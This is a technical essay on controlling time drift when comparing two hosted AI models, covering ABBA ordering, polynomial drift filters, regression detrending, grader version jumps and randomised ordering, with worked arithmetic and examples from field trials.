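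A hosted model can take seconds or minutes to answer, but slots of one call each still keep the two halves of a pair close together in time. Batches can work nearly as well if the evaluator sends their calls in parallel. In an agent benchmark, the smallest practical slot is one complete task, because the requests within a task depend on one another. Slots of a whole run make sense mainly when the test software cannot switch models partway through.

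Unlike users of a single-pan balance, evaluators can also send the same task to both models at once. The time between the two calls is then close to zero, so drift shared by both models cancels, for almost any shape of drift. ABBA remains useful when rate limits or the test software prevent simultaneous calls.

If the drift comes from a hosted grader, the grading calls need to follow the ABBA order too, because the drift in a score depends on when the grader marks the answer, not when the model writes it. If an evaluator collected every answer in ABBA order but had the grader mark all of A's answers on Monday and all of B's on Tuesday, the comparison would have the full bias of a sequential run.

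### The same question within a pair

Within each pair, A and B should receive the same question. In a block, the first question goes to A and then to B, and the second goes to B and then to A. If the questions raise or lower both models' scores by *q*₁ and *q*₂, the two differences are

(*a* + *q*₁) − (*b* + *q*₁ + *r*) = (*a* − *b*) − *r*

(*a* + *q*₂ + 3*r*) − (*b* + *q*₂ + 2*r*) = (*a* − *b*) + *r*.

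Each question's difficulty cancels within its pair, as in Chen's agent study, but here the drift also cancels when the evaluator averages the two pairs.

If the models received different questions, differences in question difficulty would add to the random error. When pass rates vary across questions with a standard deviation of 30 points, the difference in pass rate between two randomly chosen questions has a standard deviation of about 42 points. Over 500 pairs, that alone would contribute a standard error of 1.9 points.

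Using one question for all four slots would also cancel the question's difficulty, but the same number of calls would then cover half as many questions. This makes it a poor choice for an evaluator who wants the result to hold beyond the benchmark.

### Swapping answers in front of a judge

In some evaluations, a judge model compares two answers side by side. The judge may favour whichever answer comes first, so evaluators often run the comparison twice, swapping the order the second time. Averaging the two results cancels this bias, much as ABBA cancels steady drift. If coming first adds *p* points to an answer's score, A's measured lead is (*a* − *b*) + *p* when A comes first and (*a* − *b*) − *p* when it comes second, and the average is *a* − *b*.

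This bias comes from an answer's position in the prompt, not the time of the call. It would exist even if the judge never changed, and running the models in ABBA order would not remove it. Swapping the answers does not correct for drift that occurred while A and B were generating them.

Side-by-side judging has an advantage when the judge drifts, because both answers are in the same call and a general shift towards strictness or leniency affects them equally. However, the judge's preference for the answer shown first can still change between the two calls. If that preference was worth 4 points in the first call and 1 in the second, swapping the order would leave an error of 1.5 points. The evaluator should therefore make the two calls close together.

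## How does polynomial drift removal work?

Swanson and Schlamminger designed their method for measurements that alternate A, B, A, B and so on. This order leaves the drift from one slot to the next in the measured difference, and the method removes that error after the readings are taken. It first applies a filter that cancels the drift within short runs of neighbouring readings, then combines the filtered values into one estimate with a weighted average.

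They write each reading as

A: background + η + noise

B: background − η + noise.

The background is the level midway between the two models, including any drift, and the signal η (eta) is half the difference A − B. If A's true level is 73 and B's is 70, the background starts at 71.5 and η is 1.5. The method estimates η, so an evaluator has to double the estimate and its standard error to get the difference between the models and the standard error of that difference.

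### Filtering neighbouring readings

With readings *u*₁ from A and *u*₂ from B, half the difference, (*u*₁ − *u*₂)/2, gives η if the background is constant. If the background is rising, half of one slot's rise remains. Subtracting the next difference from this one removes the rise as well. For three readings in the order A, B, A,

[(*u*₁ − *u*₂) − (*u*₂ − *u*₃)] / 4 = (*u*₁ − 2*u*₂ + *u*₃) / 4.

A drift that adds 0, *r* and 2*r* contributes 0 − 2*r* + 2*r* = 0. The signal changes sign at every slot, as the weights do, so its terms add together and contribute (η + 2η + η)/4 = η.

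Each further round of subtraction lowers the degree of the background polynomial by one. A filter of order *p* uses *p* rounds, so its weights are the binomial coefficients with alternating signs, divided by 2^*p*.

| Order *p* | Filter | Drift removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (*u*₁ − *u*₂) / 2 | constant |
| 2 | (*u*₁ − 2*u*₂ + *u*₃) / 4 | constant, linear |
| 3 | (*u*₁ − 3*u*₂ + 3*u*₃ − *u*₄) / 8 | constant, linear, quadratic |

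When the run of readings starts with a B, all the signs flip. The paper's equations show that a filter of order *p* removes powers of drift only up to *p* − 1, so removing a cubic drift requires *p* = 4. The abstract instead describes the method as removing drift "up to polynomial order p".

### Averaging the filtered values

A test with *N* readings produces *N* − *p* filtered values. Nearby values use some of the same readings, so they share noise. With *p* = 2, adjacent filtered values have a correlation of 2/3, and values two slots apart have a correlation of 1/6. Swanson and Schlamminger combine the values by generalised least squares, a standard method for averaging values whose errors are correlated. Among weights that add up to 1, it uses those that minimise the variance of the result.

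Take five readings in the order A, B, A, B, A, with *p* = 2. There are three filtered values, and generalised least squares gives them weights of 2/3, −1/3 and 2/3. Multiplying out gives the weight of each original reading:

1/6, −1/4, 1/6, −1/4, 1/6.

A few inputs show what these weights do:

- A constant background of 1 gives 3/6 − 2/4 = 0.
- A straight line, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, gives (1 + 3 + 5)/6 − (2 + 4)/4 = 0.
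- A pure signal, η, −η, η, −η, η, gives 3η/6 + 2η/4 = η.
- A quadratic drift, 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, gives 35/6 − 20/4 = 5/6, so it does not cancel.

If A starts at 73, B starts at 70 and both drift up 1 point per slot, the readings in the order ABABA are 73, 71, 75, 73 and 77. The weighted sum is 225/6 − 144/4 = 1.5, and doubling it gives the true difference of 3.

Each A has a weight of half of 1/3, and each B has a weight of half of 1/2, so the result is half the difference between A's plain average and B's. The same holds for any odd number of readings when *p* = 2. As in ABA, the extra A at the end gives both models the same average time, so plain averages are enough to cancel a steady drift. The filter does more than compare plain averages when *N* is even or *p* is higher.

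### What the correction costs

For *p* = 2 and an odd number of readings, the variance of the estimate is σ²*N*/(*N*² − 1), where σ² is the noise variance of one reading. The smallest possible variance is σ²/*N*, so the ratio between them is

*N*² / (*N*² − 1).

With five readings, this ratio is 25/24, a statistical loss of about 2%. With 15 readings, the efficiency is 224/225, or 0.996. Gläser's overlapping ABA groups have an efficiency of only 0.968 with the same readings, because they give the first and last A readings half the weight of the other A readings.

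Removing more complicated drift carries a larger penalty, but the penalty shrinks quickly as the test grows. The figures below come from applying the paper's formula for this penalty to even numbers of alternating readings.

| Readings | Cost of removing drift up to quadratic | Cost of removing drift up to quartic |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12% | impossible |
| 8 | 2.5% | 9.7% |
| 20 | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| 30 | 0.2% | 0.6% |
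| 100 | 0.02% | 0.05% |

Swanson and Schlamminger call the increase in standard error from removing drift negligible above 30 readings. They also found that the standard error is smallest when *N* − *p* is odd. With an even number of readings, *p* = 3 has the same standard error as *p* = 2 and also removes quadratic drift. They therefore suggest *p* = 2 for an odd number of readings and *p* = 3 for an even number.

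For hosted models, *N* is the number of slots, not the number of calls. If an evaluator alternates 1,200 single calls, the correction barely increases the standard error. If the software can only run a whole benchmark at a time and there is time for four runs, correcting for linear drift increases the standard error by 12% with ABAB and not at all with ABBA, although a single ABBA block would not remove quadratic drift. Swanson and Schlamminger prefer patterns such as ABBA when a few readings are precise enough.

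In the previous section's example of an eight-hour change of grader, the drift was exactly quadratic, and alternating the models every 15 minutes left an error of −0.125 points. Applying a filter with *p* = 3 to the same 32 readings would remove that error entirely, while increasing the standard error by about 0.15%. Real drift is unlikely to be exactly quadratic.

### Three objections to ABBA

Swanson and Schlamminger give three reasons for preferring alternation, all of which come from the laboratory.

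Their first objection is that ABBA treats the two B readings differently. The experimenter changes the set-up before the first B but not before the second, so the two may have different uncertainties and drift. This hardly applies to API calls if each one is a fresh request, though caching is a partial exception. According to OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201*, when a prompt of at least 1,024 tokens begins with recently processed text, OpenAI can route it to the server that processed that text. If every task starts with the same long instructions, B's second call may be more likely than its first to reach a particular server. That would matter only if the servers behaved differently, as Anthropic's did during the misrouting in 2025. Alternating A and B would help only a little, since B's previous call would still be only two calls earlier.

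The second objection is that the experimenter has to choose the pattern in advance. ABBA does not remove curved drift, so a new measurement with a better pattern may be necessary. This objection applies only to a single block. The signs of its readings, + − − +, follow a parabola, so no calculation can separate the difference between the models from a quadratic drift. With two or more blocks, an evaluator can remove a quadratic drift afterwards, much as Swanson and Schlamminger correct ABAB data. The correction raises the standard error by 2.5% with two blocks and by about 0.01% with eight.

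The third problem is missing readings. ABBA cancels drift only if all four readings are present, so a lost reading or an outlier can force the experimenter to discard the other three. Tests of hosted models also have this problem if the evaluator simply averages the blocks, because API calls sometimes time out or hit rate limits. Software can repeat a failed call, but the repeat comes late, and unequal timing within the two pairs brings back some of the drift. Fitting the drift by regression largely avoids the problem, because a regression can use the actual time of each call and does not need complete blocks.

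Alternation has a drawback when A and B receive the same question in each pair. In the order A, B, A, B, every question's difference is (*a* − *b*) − *r*, where *r* is the drift per slot. An analysis that uses only differences within questions cannot separate *r* from the difference between the models. The filter avoids this by also comparing B's answer with A's answer to the next question, which reintroduces some of the variation in question difficulty. With hundreds of short slots, both that variation's effect on the result and *r* are tiny. ABBA avoids the problem because half of the questions go to B first.

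### The same correction as a regression

Most evaluators will find it easier to fit a regression, which statistical software does in one line:

score = *c* + δ*x* + β₁*t* + β₂*t*² + … + noise.

Here *x* is +½ for A and −½ for B, *t* is the time of the call, and δ is the difference A − B. If the slots are equally spaced and the noise has the same variance throughout, a regression with powers of time up to *p* − 1 gives exactly the same answer as a filter of order *p*. The filter discards the part of the data that those powers of time could explain, and generalised least squares then makes the best use of what remains, while ordinary regression does both in one step.

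Brain-imaging researchers routinely analyse data in this way. AFNI's *3dDeconvolve*, a program for analysing brain scans, models the data as the sum of the response to a stimulus, a baseline that can include drift, and noise. Its documentation calls the baseline terms "regressors of no interest" because researchers include them only to keep drift out of the estimated response.

In complete, evenly spaced ABBA blocks, adding a linear time term does not change δ, the estimated difference between the models. Both models' slots have the same average time, so time and model are uncorrelated. The time term does change the standard error that the software reports, because without the term the software treats the drift as extra noise.

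How much this matters depends on the number of calls in each slot. Suppose there are ten blocks, each slot holds 100 calls, both models pass about 70% of tasks on average, and the drift raises scores by 10 points over the whole test. The noise in one slot's pass rate has a standard deviation of 4.6 points. An analysis that ignores time would estimate it at about 5.5 points and report a standard error about 20% too large. With one call per slot, the random variation between right and wrong answers is so large that the same drift would barely change the estimate. Krotka, Posch and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Modeling to Adjust for Time Trends in Adaptive Platform Trials*, found the same effect in simulated drug trials. When time trends were strong and the analysis ignored the blocks in which patients had entered the trial, it overestimated the variance and became too cautious.

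The regression assumes that drift changes both models' scores by the same amount on the scale used for scoring. *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls* (Bofill Roig, Krotka and colleagues, 2022) shows why the scale matters for outcomes with only two values, such as right and wrong. Researchers often analyse these with logistic regression, which uses the logarithm of the odds of success, or log-odds. Drift that is equal for both groups in log-odds is generally unequal in percentage points, and vice versa. If a stricter grader lowers the log-odds of passing by 0.5, a model at 90% falls to about 85%, while a model at 60% falls to about 48%. The regression above would include most of the second model's extra loss in its estimate of the difference between the models.

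### Detrending a sequential run

An evaluator can fit the same regression to data from a sequential run, but time and model are then strongly correlated. All the calls to A come before the calls to B, so a downward drift looks much like B being the worse model.

If time runs from −1 at the start of the test to +1 at the end, with the switch from A to B at 0, the squared correlation between time and the model variable *x* is 3/4 for many evenly spaced calls. Including other variables in a regression multiplies the variance of the estimated δ by 1/(1 − *R*²), where *R*² is the share of the variation in *x* that those variables can explain. With a linear time term, this factor is 1/(1 − 3/4) = 4. Adding a quadratic term leaves the factor at 4, because a parabola centred on the switch has the same average over both halves of the test. Adding a cubic term raises *R*² to 55/64 and the factor to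 64/9, or about 7.1.

The following table applies this to 1,200 calls, 600 to each model, with pass rates of about 70%.

| Powers of time in the regression | Variance factor, sequential run | Standard error, sequential run | Standard error, alternating calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 2.6 points | 2.6 points |
| up to quadratic | 4 | 5.3 points | 2.6 points |
| up to quartic | 7.1 | 7.1 points | 2.6 points |
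| up to sixth power | 10.2 | 8.5 points | 2.6 points |

A low-degree polynomial cannot fit the difference between the models when they alternate, because the difference flips at every slot. If one model's runs all come before the other's, the difference changes only once, which is slow enough for a polynomial to fit much of it.

Education researchers have studied the same arithmetic in regression discontinuity designs, where everyone on one side of a cut-off score receives a treatment, such as extra teaching, and nobody on the other side does. The cut-off corresponds to the moment when the evaluator switches from A to B. *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education Evaluations* (2008), published by IES, the research arm of the US Department of Education, gives a factor of 4.00 for evenly spread scores with the cut-off in the middle, which exactly matches a sequential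 run with a linear time term. The factor is 2.75 if the scores are normally distributed. IES also stresses that these designs give an unbiased answer only if the analyst has chosen the right shape for the relationship between score and outcome.

In practice the penalty can be larger. *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education* used data from four published studies and found that the design needed 9 to 17 times as many schools or students as a randomised trial. This was mainly because analysts often use only the observations near the cut-off, where a simple curve is more believable. An evaluator who kept only the calls made shortly before and after the switch to B would lose data in the same way.

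Removing the trend first and comparing the models afterwards is worse still. If A is 3 points better, there is no drift and A runs first, a straight line fitted to all the scores slopes downward because B's scores are lower. If the evaluator subtracts that line and then compares the averages, only a quarter of the difference, 0.75 points, remains. Fitting the time terms and the model difference in the same regression avoids this bias, although the standard error still doubles.

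### Choosing the degree

A low-degree polynomial may leave drift in the result, and a high-degree one may add random error. Pei, Lee and colleagues point out in *Local Polynomial Order in Regression Discontinuity Designs* that the degree can't be chosen only to reduce bias, because that would always favour a higher degree. No degree is certain to remove all the drift. Swanson and Schlamminger note that slow random fluctuations in an instrument contain terms of every degree, and terms of a higher degree than the filter removes still bias the average.

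With pass-or-fail scores, even considerable drift is hard to detect, so it is unreliable to correct for drift only when a test finds it. Swanson and Schlamminger describe such a test, which compares how well the data fit a constant difference with and without the filter. In a sequential run of 1,200 calls at a pass rate of 70%, the estimate of the total linear drift has a standard error of about 9 points. A real drift of 9 points would bias the comparison by 4.5 points, and a significance test would usually miss it. NIST's *Drift*, a page of its statistics handbook, gives similar advice for short-term drift in measuring instruments. It says that trying to establish the extent of the drift is difficult and probably unproductive, and recommends designs that reduce its effect.

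The evaluator may also be tempted to try several degrees and keep the one that gives the most welcome answer. Swanson and Schlamminger count the freedom to choose the degree after taking the data as an advantage. In a long alternating test, this freedom does little harm because every low degree gives nearly the same result, but in a sequential run it can do a great deal of harm. If the models are equal and there is no drift, an evaluator who analyzes a sequential run without a time term, with a linear term and with a cubic has a 5% chance of a false positive in each analysis, but about a 12% chance of finding a significant difference in at least one. With 1,200 alternating calls, the chance of at least one false positive stays at almost exactly 5%.

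Gelman and Imbens (2019), in *Why High-Order Polynomials Should Not Be Used in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, argue against fitting third- or higher-degree polynomials to the whole range of data, because the estimates are noisy and sensitive to the degree, and the confidence intervals miss the true value too often. In a later reply to another economist, *Stable Adjustments in Regression Discontinuity* (2026), they accept that linear and quadratic fits near the cut-off can also produce significant results when there is no effect. Their criticism applies directly to detrended sequential runs, but much less to alternating or ABBA data, where the time terms are nearly uncorrelated with which AI model is being tested.

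An evaluator can guard against both problems by choosing the polynomial's degree before looking at the difference between the models, then reporting how the result changes with one or two other degrees. *A Measurement of Newton's Gravitational Constant* reports a similar check, although its polynomials described how a balance responded to different loads, not how it drifted over time. The physicists fitted curves with 1 to 67 parameters, and the choice of curve hardly affected their signal of about 784.9 micrograms, which stayed within 1.3 nanograms, or less than two parts in a million.

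Agreement between several polynomials is less reassuring if the drift is not smooth. Krotka and colleagues tested splines, which are polynomials joined smoothly end to end, in simulated trials that compared some patients with a control group partly recruited earlier. The splines kept false positives at the intended rate when the drift was smooth and equal in all groups, but produced too many when it moved in sudden steps.

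## What happens when the drift is a sudden jump?

ABBA ordering and polynomial drift removal both suit smooth drift, but the best-documented changes in hosted models are jumps. For a jump common to both models, the test order matters far more than the choice of polynomial. If the evaluator alternates the models call by call, the jump barely changes the measured difference. If the evaluator finishes testing one model before starting the other, the jump can shift the difference by its full size, and fitting a polynomial may not help.

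A jump that affects both models typically comes from a change to a shared grader, as in the Monday and Tuesday example. A gateway that forwards calls to both models could also cause one, for example by starting to truncate long prompts.

### One ABBA block

Suppose A's true level is 73 and B's is 70, and both models' expected scores jump by 4 points. The effect on an ABBA block depends on when the jump happens.

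| Moment of the jump | Readings (A, B, B, A) | Measured difference | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| between the 1st and 2nd readings | 73, 74, 74, 77 | 1 | −2 |
| between the 2nd and 3rd readings | 73, 70, 74, 77 | 3 | 0 |
| between the 3rd and 4th readings | 73, 70, 70, 77 | 5 | +2 |
| before or after the block | 77, 74, 74, 77 or 73, 70, 70, 73 | 3 | 0 |

For a jump of size *h*, the error is therefore −*h*/2, 0 or +*h*/2. A jump in the middle of the block causes no error, because each model has one reading before it and one after. An error of half the jump is large, but it affects only one block, so averaging over 100 blocks divides it by 100.

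### A limit for any number of pairs

The same reasoning gives a limit on the error for longer tests. Let the test have *N* slots, half for each model. At the moment of the jump, let *L* be the number of A slots so far minus the number of B slots so far. A then has *L* fewer slots than B after the jump. Each slot counts for 2/*N* of its model's average, so the error in A − B is

−(2/*N*) × *L* × *h*.

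In ABBA, ABAB and any other sequence of complete pairs, *L* is 0 after each pair and +1 or −1 in the middle of one. A single jump therefore causes no error if it falls between pairs, and an error of size 2*h*/*N* if it falls within one.

Any drift, smooth or not, is a series of changes *c*₁, *c*₂, *c*₃ and so on from one slot to the next. Each change acts like a small jump, and their errors add up:

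error = −(2/*N*) × (*L*₁*c*₁ + *L*₂*c*₂ + *L*₃*c*₃ + …).

Mathematicians call this rearrangement summation by parts. Because *L* is never larger than 1 in size, the error is at most

(2/*N*) × (|*c*₁| + |*c*₂| + |*c*₃| + …).

This limit holds for any shape of drift, even if the calls are unevenly spaced. With 400 calls in pairs, a 10-point jump biases the measured difference by at most 2/400 × 10 = 0.05 points. If both models pass about 70% of their tasks, the standard error of the difference is 4.6 points, about 90 times as large. Doubling the number of calls halves the bias but divides the random error by only 1.4.

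A fault that appears and later disappears counts as two jumps, the fall and the recovery. A 10-point fault that the provider fixes during the test can therefore cause an error of at most 0.1 points in 400 calls.

The error from a jump has the same limit in ABBA and ABAB, but its direction differs. In ABAB, B always comes second, so an upward jump inside a pair always favours B. The errors from several upward jumps can therefore add up in ABAB, while they tend to cancel in ABBA. Swanson and Schlamminger derived the bias of plain ABAB for slow drift. In terms of A − B, this bias equals the average change from one slot to the next. For a single jump, that is about *h*/*N*, the average of the two possible errors, 0 and 2*h*/*N*.

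### Batches and parallel calls

When a slot contains many calls, *N* is the number of slots. The table shows the largest error that a 10-point jump can cause in a test of 400 calls.

| Order | Calls per slot | Largest error in A − B |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential run | 200 | 10 points |
| One ABBA block | 100 | 5 points |
| Ten ABBA blocks | 10 | 0.5 points |
| One hundred ABBA blocks | 1 | 0.05 points |

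The limit still holds if the jump happens in the middle of a batch. That batch's average rises by part of the jump and the next batch's average rises by the rest, so the two changes add up to 10 points.

The error can be larger when software sends many pairs at once. If 20 pairs are in progress when the jump happens, the grader might mark A's answer before it and B's answer after it in all 20. Each of these pairs adds 2*h*/*N* to the error, so the largest error in the example is 1 point instead of 0.05. Sending the two calls of each pair together, or grading the two answers together if the grader changes, keeps the number of split pairs small.

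If a call fails, the evaluator can discard the other call in its pair, and the limit still holds for the remaining pairs.

### Grader changes that affect answers unequally

A grader change rarely moves every score by the same amount. Differences between tasks matter little if both answers in a pair are for the same task. Li found that a stricter scoring prompt shifted scores more on summaries than on answers from another data set, HelpSteer2. In a benchmark that mixed the two, the shift would cancel in every pair that the grader marked entirely before or entirely after the change, and only pairs split by the change would contribute an error.

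Differences between answers to the same task are a bigger problem. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* sorts grader changes into three kinds: a shift of the whole scale, a change in how the grader ranks the work, and a loss of the ability to tell good work from bad, as happened with Mistral-Small 3.2. The change from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 came closest to a shift of the whole scale. Scores rose by about 0.3 standard deviations on both a small set built for the audit and a larger pool of research proposals. From Gemma 3 to Gemma 4, the direction of the change depended on the proposal's quality.

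The study also tried using a single curve to convert old scores into new ones. The curve could correct the average, but it explained less than 8% of the variation in how far individual proposals' scores moved. In a comparison of two models, the remaining variation is just extra noise if it is unrelated to which model wrote the answer. But if the new grader is harsher on one model's kind of answer, the difference between the models really changes under that grader, and the 2/*N* limit does not cover that change.

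With that qualification, alternation protects well against even the largest grader changes on record. Sunkavalli measured a 133-point drop between two Claude Sonnet versions. If that drop happened during 400 gradings done in pairs and affected both models' essays equally, it would shift the comparison by at most 0.7 points.

### Sequential runs

In a sequential run, A's slots accumulate without any B slots to balance them, so *L* grows until the evaluator switches models. If the jump comes after a fraction *f* of the calls, the size of the error is

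- 2*fh* up to the midpoint
- 2(1 − *f*)*h* after the midpoint.

The error reaches the full *h* when the jump comes at the midpoint. If the jump is equally likely at any moment, the average size of the error is *h*/2, however many calls the evaluator makes.

A jump at the midpoint happens at exactly the moment of the switch from A to B. It adds nothing to A's scores and *h* to all of B's, which is also what the scores would look like if B were *h* points better. The regression from the previous section shows why a polynomial cannot help. With *x* equal to +½ for A and −½ for B, the jump adds *h*(½ − *x*) to each score, and

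δ*x* + *h*(½ − *x*) = *h*/2 + (δ − *h*)*x*.

The regression's intercept absorbs the constant *h*/2, and the estimated difference becomes δ − *h* instead of δ. Adding powers of time, up to any degree, does not correct this, because the intercept and the model variable already fit the jump perfectly, and it increases the standard error. Adding a term for the jump itself also fails, because that term and the model variable contain the same information. The evaluator needs other data, such as new calls to A after the change.

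When the jump comes at another time, a polynomial can reduce the error, increase it, or reverse its direction. The following figures are for an upward jump of 10 points in a long sequential run with A first. They follow from how the regression splits the jump between the time terms and the model variable.

| Jump after | Error with no time term | Error with a linear term | Error with terms up to cubic |
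|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the calls | −10 points | −10 points | −10 points |
| 60% | −8 points | −3.2 points | +0.3 points |
| 75% | −5 points | +2.5 points | +3.0 points |
| 90% | −2 points | +2.8 points | −1.2 points |

A quadratic term adds nothing to the linear one here. The cubic looks excellent for a jump at 60%, but an evaluator who doesn't know when the jump happened has no reason to expect such a good result. A jump at 75% makes the fitted line slope upwards. The line then overestimates how much the jump raised B's scores relative to A's, so the regression shows A with a lead it doesn't have.

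Gelman and Imbens describe the same fault in regression discontinuity studies. They have seen too many implausible results in which the estimated jump at the cut-off cancels or magnifies an opposite jump in the fitted curve. They also argue that the shape of the curve is often a secondary issue, because no curve in one variable corrects for an imbalance in another. In a sequential run, the grader's version can be that other variable. If the old grader scored A and the new one scored B, adjusting for time cannot correct for the difference, because the new grader scored no answers from A.

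### Fitting a polynomial to alternating calls

In alternating data, a polynomial fits part of the jump but has little bias left to remove. LibreTexts' *Fourier-Legendre Series* gives the mathematics of the fit. It writes a step from 0 to 1 at the midpoint as a sum of Legendre polynomials, a family of polynomials that are uncorrelated with one another between −1 and +1:

step = ½ + ¾*P*₁ − (7/16)*P*₃ + …

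*P*₁ is a straight line and *P*₃ is a cubic. Their average squares are 1/3 and 1/7, and the variance of the step is ¼. The line therefore accounts for (9/16 × 1/3) / ¼ = 3/4 of the variance that the jump adds to the scores. The cubic accounts for another 7/64, which brings the total to about 86%. Higher degrees add less and less. LibreTexts shows that even the sum of the first 21 terms overshoots near the jump.

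These shares are the same as the shares of the difference between A and B that detrending removes in a sequential run, calculated in the previous section, because a jump at the midpoint has the same shape as a switch from A to B. When the models alternate, the polynomial can absorb most of the jump without removing any of the difference between them.

As with smooth drift, correcting for a jump makes the standard error more accurate, mainly with large batches. Suppose a test has 40 slots of 100 calls, pass rates are around 70%, and scores jump by 10 points halfway through. Ignoring time makes the standard error about 48% too large. A linear term reduces the excess to about 14%, and a cubic to about 8%. Analysing the differences within pairs works better than either, because a jump between two pairs has no effect and a jump inside one makes the standard error only about 6% too large. With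 one call per slot, ignoring a 10-point jump makes the standard error less than 1% too large.

A sudden jump has little effect on the estimated difference. In an ABAB test of 400 calls with a 10-point jump near the midpoint, the error without a time term is 0 points if the jump falls between pairs and −0.05 if it splits a pair. With a linear time term, the errors are about +0.04 and −0.01, respectively.

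Very short tests are different. With four readings in the order ABAB, a jump of *h* causes an error of −*h*/2, 0 or −*h*/2, depending on whether it falls in the first, second or third gap between readings. Swanson and Schlamminger's filter for quadratic drift changes these errors to −*h*/4, +*h*/2 and −*h*/4. The largest possible error is still half the jump, but it now comes from a jump in the middle gap, which causes no error without the filter.

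### When the version keeps switching

The 2/*N* limit is useful when the service changes a few times during the test. It is much less useful when a provider runs two versions of a grader at once and requests keep switching between them. The number of changes then grows with the number of calls, so making more calls no longer shrinks the limit.

Suppose the two versions differ by 10 points and the evaluator makes 400 calls in pairs.

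| Behaviour of the grader | Limit on the error | Typical size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| One permanent change | 0.05 points | 0 or 0.05 points |
| 5% chance of switching at each call | about 1 point | 0.1 to 0.2 points |
| Random choice between the versions for every call | about 10 points | 0.5 points |

The limit is still correct in the last row, but it allows for the worst case, in which the switches follow the test order. For example, a gateway might alternate strictly between two servers while the evaluator alternates between A and B. All of A's answers would then come from one version and all of B's from the other, and the comparison would be wrong by the full 10 points. An ABBA order would cancel the error from this pattern.

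If the gateway chooses at random, the switching is ordinary noise. Each call's expected score varies with a standard deviation of 5 points, so the difference between two averages of 200 calls varies by

√(5²/200 + 5²/200) = 0.5 points.

For independent pass-or-fail scores, the usual standard error already includes this variation, because it is based on the overall spread of the results. The order of the calls doesn't affect the standard error.

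A provider may also change the proportions of a mixture, as Anthropic did by accident in 2025. The evaluator can then treat the average score as the drift and the scatter around it as noise. If a shared grader went through the same change as in the earlier misrouting example, its average score would fall by about 3 points. Over 400 paired calls, that fall could bias the comparison by at most about 0.015 points, even though individual calls would keep switching between good and faulty servers.

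Sticky routing makes the noise larger. Suppose the test software uses 20 worker processes that each make 20 of the 400 grading calls, and the gateway assigns each worker at random to one version of the grader and keeps it there. If ten workers handle only A's answers and the other ten only B's, there are just ten random draws for each model. The switching then adds an error of

√(5²/10 + 5²/10) = 2.2 points,

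and more calls per worker do not reduce it. If every worker instead handles complete pairs, both answers to each task go to the same version of the grader, and this error cancels.

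## Should the order be fixed or random?

ABBA is a fixed order, so it can line up with a periodic pattern in the drift. Choosing the order by coin toss removes that risk and gives the evaluator a sound basis for the standard error. In agriculture, randomising the order could reduce precision, and statisticians argued for years about whether it was worth it. With short API calls, the loss of precision is very small if the evaluator runs A and B close together in pairs and tosses a coin for the order within each pair.

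### Rhythms that match the test order

Suppose both models' scores follow a daily cycle that rises *R* points above the average and falls *R* points below it. An evaluator takes a reading every 12 hours, starting at the peak, so the drift in the four readings is +*R*, −*R*, +*R*, −*R*. With ABAB, both of A's readings fall on peaks and both of B's on troughs, which shifts the difference between their average scores by 2*R* points in A's favor. With ABBA, each model has one reading at a peak and one at a trough, so the cycle cancels.

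With a reading every 6 hours, the two orders change places. If the first reading comes at angle φ of the cycle, ABBA has an error of

*R*(cos φ + sin φ),

which can reach 1.41*R*. ABAB has no error, because each model's two readings are 12 hours apart. Repeating ABBA doesn't help, since a block then lasts exactly 24 hours and every block has the same error. The eight-slot order ABBABAAB does cancel the cycle, because its second half repeats the same hours with the labels exchanged.

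| Time between readings | Largest error, ABAB | Largest error, ABBA |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 2*R* | 0 |
| 8 hours | 0.87*R* | 1.5*R* |
| 6 hours | 0 | 1.41*R* |
| 1 hour | 0.25*R* | 0.07*R* |
| 1 minute | 0.004*R* | 0.00002*R* |

These figures are for four readings, each taken at a single moment. If the evaluator instead spreads the calls evenly through each slot, both 2*R* and 1.41*R* fall to 1.27*R*.

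The rhythms reported in GPT-4o were about as large as noise alone would produce, but the larger data set from Wang and colleagues did not rule out hourly averages that typically differ from the overall average by about one point. A cycle of that size has an *R* of about 1.4, so ABAB with 12-hour gaps could be wrong by 2.8 points. If the A and B in each pair were sent a minute apart, the error would be less than 0.01 points.

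Online companies have the same problem when they compare two versions of a service by switching between them. Hu (2026), in *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks*, gives the example of a ride-hailing platform that alternates between two policies every hour. A day has an even number of hours, so the same policy runs from 8 to 9 every morning, and the platform may mistake the morning rush for an effect of that policy. Choosing a slot length that avoids known cycles helps, but the experimenter may not know all the cycles in advance.

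Close pairs don't protect against fast cycles, such as the gateway in the previous section alternating between two servers. A random order has no regular pattern that could line up with such a cycle.

### Student against Fisher

William Sealy Gosset, who published as "Student", preferred balanced layouts for field trials. One was the half-drill strip method, in which the farmer sows two varieties of cereal in long strips across the field in the order ABBA. Soil fertility often changes gradually from one side of a field to the other, much as a weighing balance drifts over time, and ABBA cancels the change if it is steady.

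Ronald Fisher, the statistician who introduced randomisation to field experiments, objected to the error estimates from fixed layouts. An experimenter estimates the error of a comparison from the scatter among plots that received the same treatment. In a fixed layout, a pattern in the soil can affect that scatter and the difference between treatments differently, so the scatter may be a poor guide to the error. If the experimenter assigns the treatments at random, the estimated error matches the actual error on average. *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"* (Speed, 1990) shows that when there is no treatment effect, the mean square between treatments and the mean square within them have the same expected value over all possible assignments, whatever the pattern in the soil.

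Fisher accepted that a balanced layout could be more precise. His 1925 textbook includes an example with a strong fertility gradient in which a systematic order would have produced smaller errors. He objected that the experimenter could not tell how small those errors were.

Barbacki and Fisher (1936), in *A Test of the Supposed Precision of Systematic Arrangements*, tried the half-drill strip method on a uniformity trial, in which the whole field grows a single variety, so the true difference between varieties was zero. They divided the wheat into 192 strips, labelled them ABBA, ABBA and so on, and compared the total yields of "A" and "B".

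| Layout | Error, as a share of the average yield |
|---|---|
| Fixed ABBA, actual error | 1.745% |
| Coin toss between ABBA and BAAB for each block, standard error | 0.699% |
| Coin toss within each pair, standard error | 0.912% |

The fixed order's error was 2.5 times the standard error of randomised blocks. Only about one randomised layout in 80 would have an error that large.

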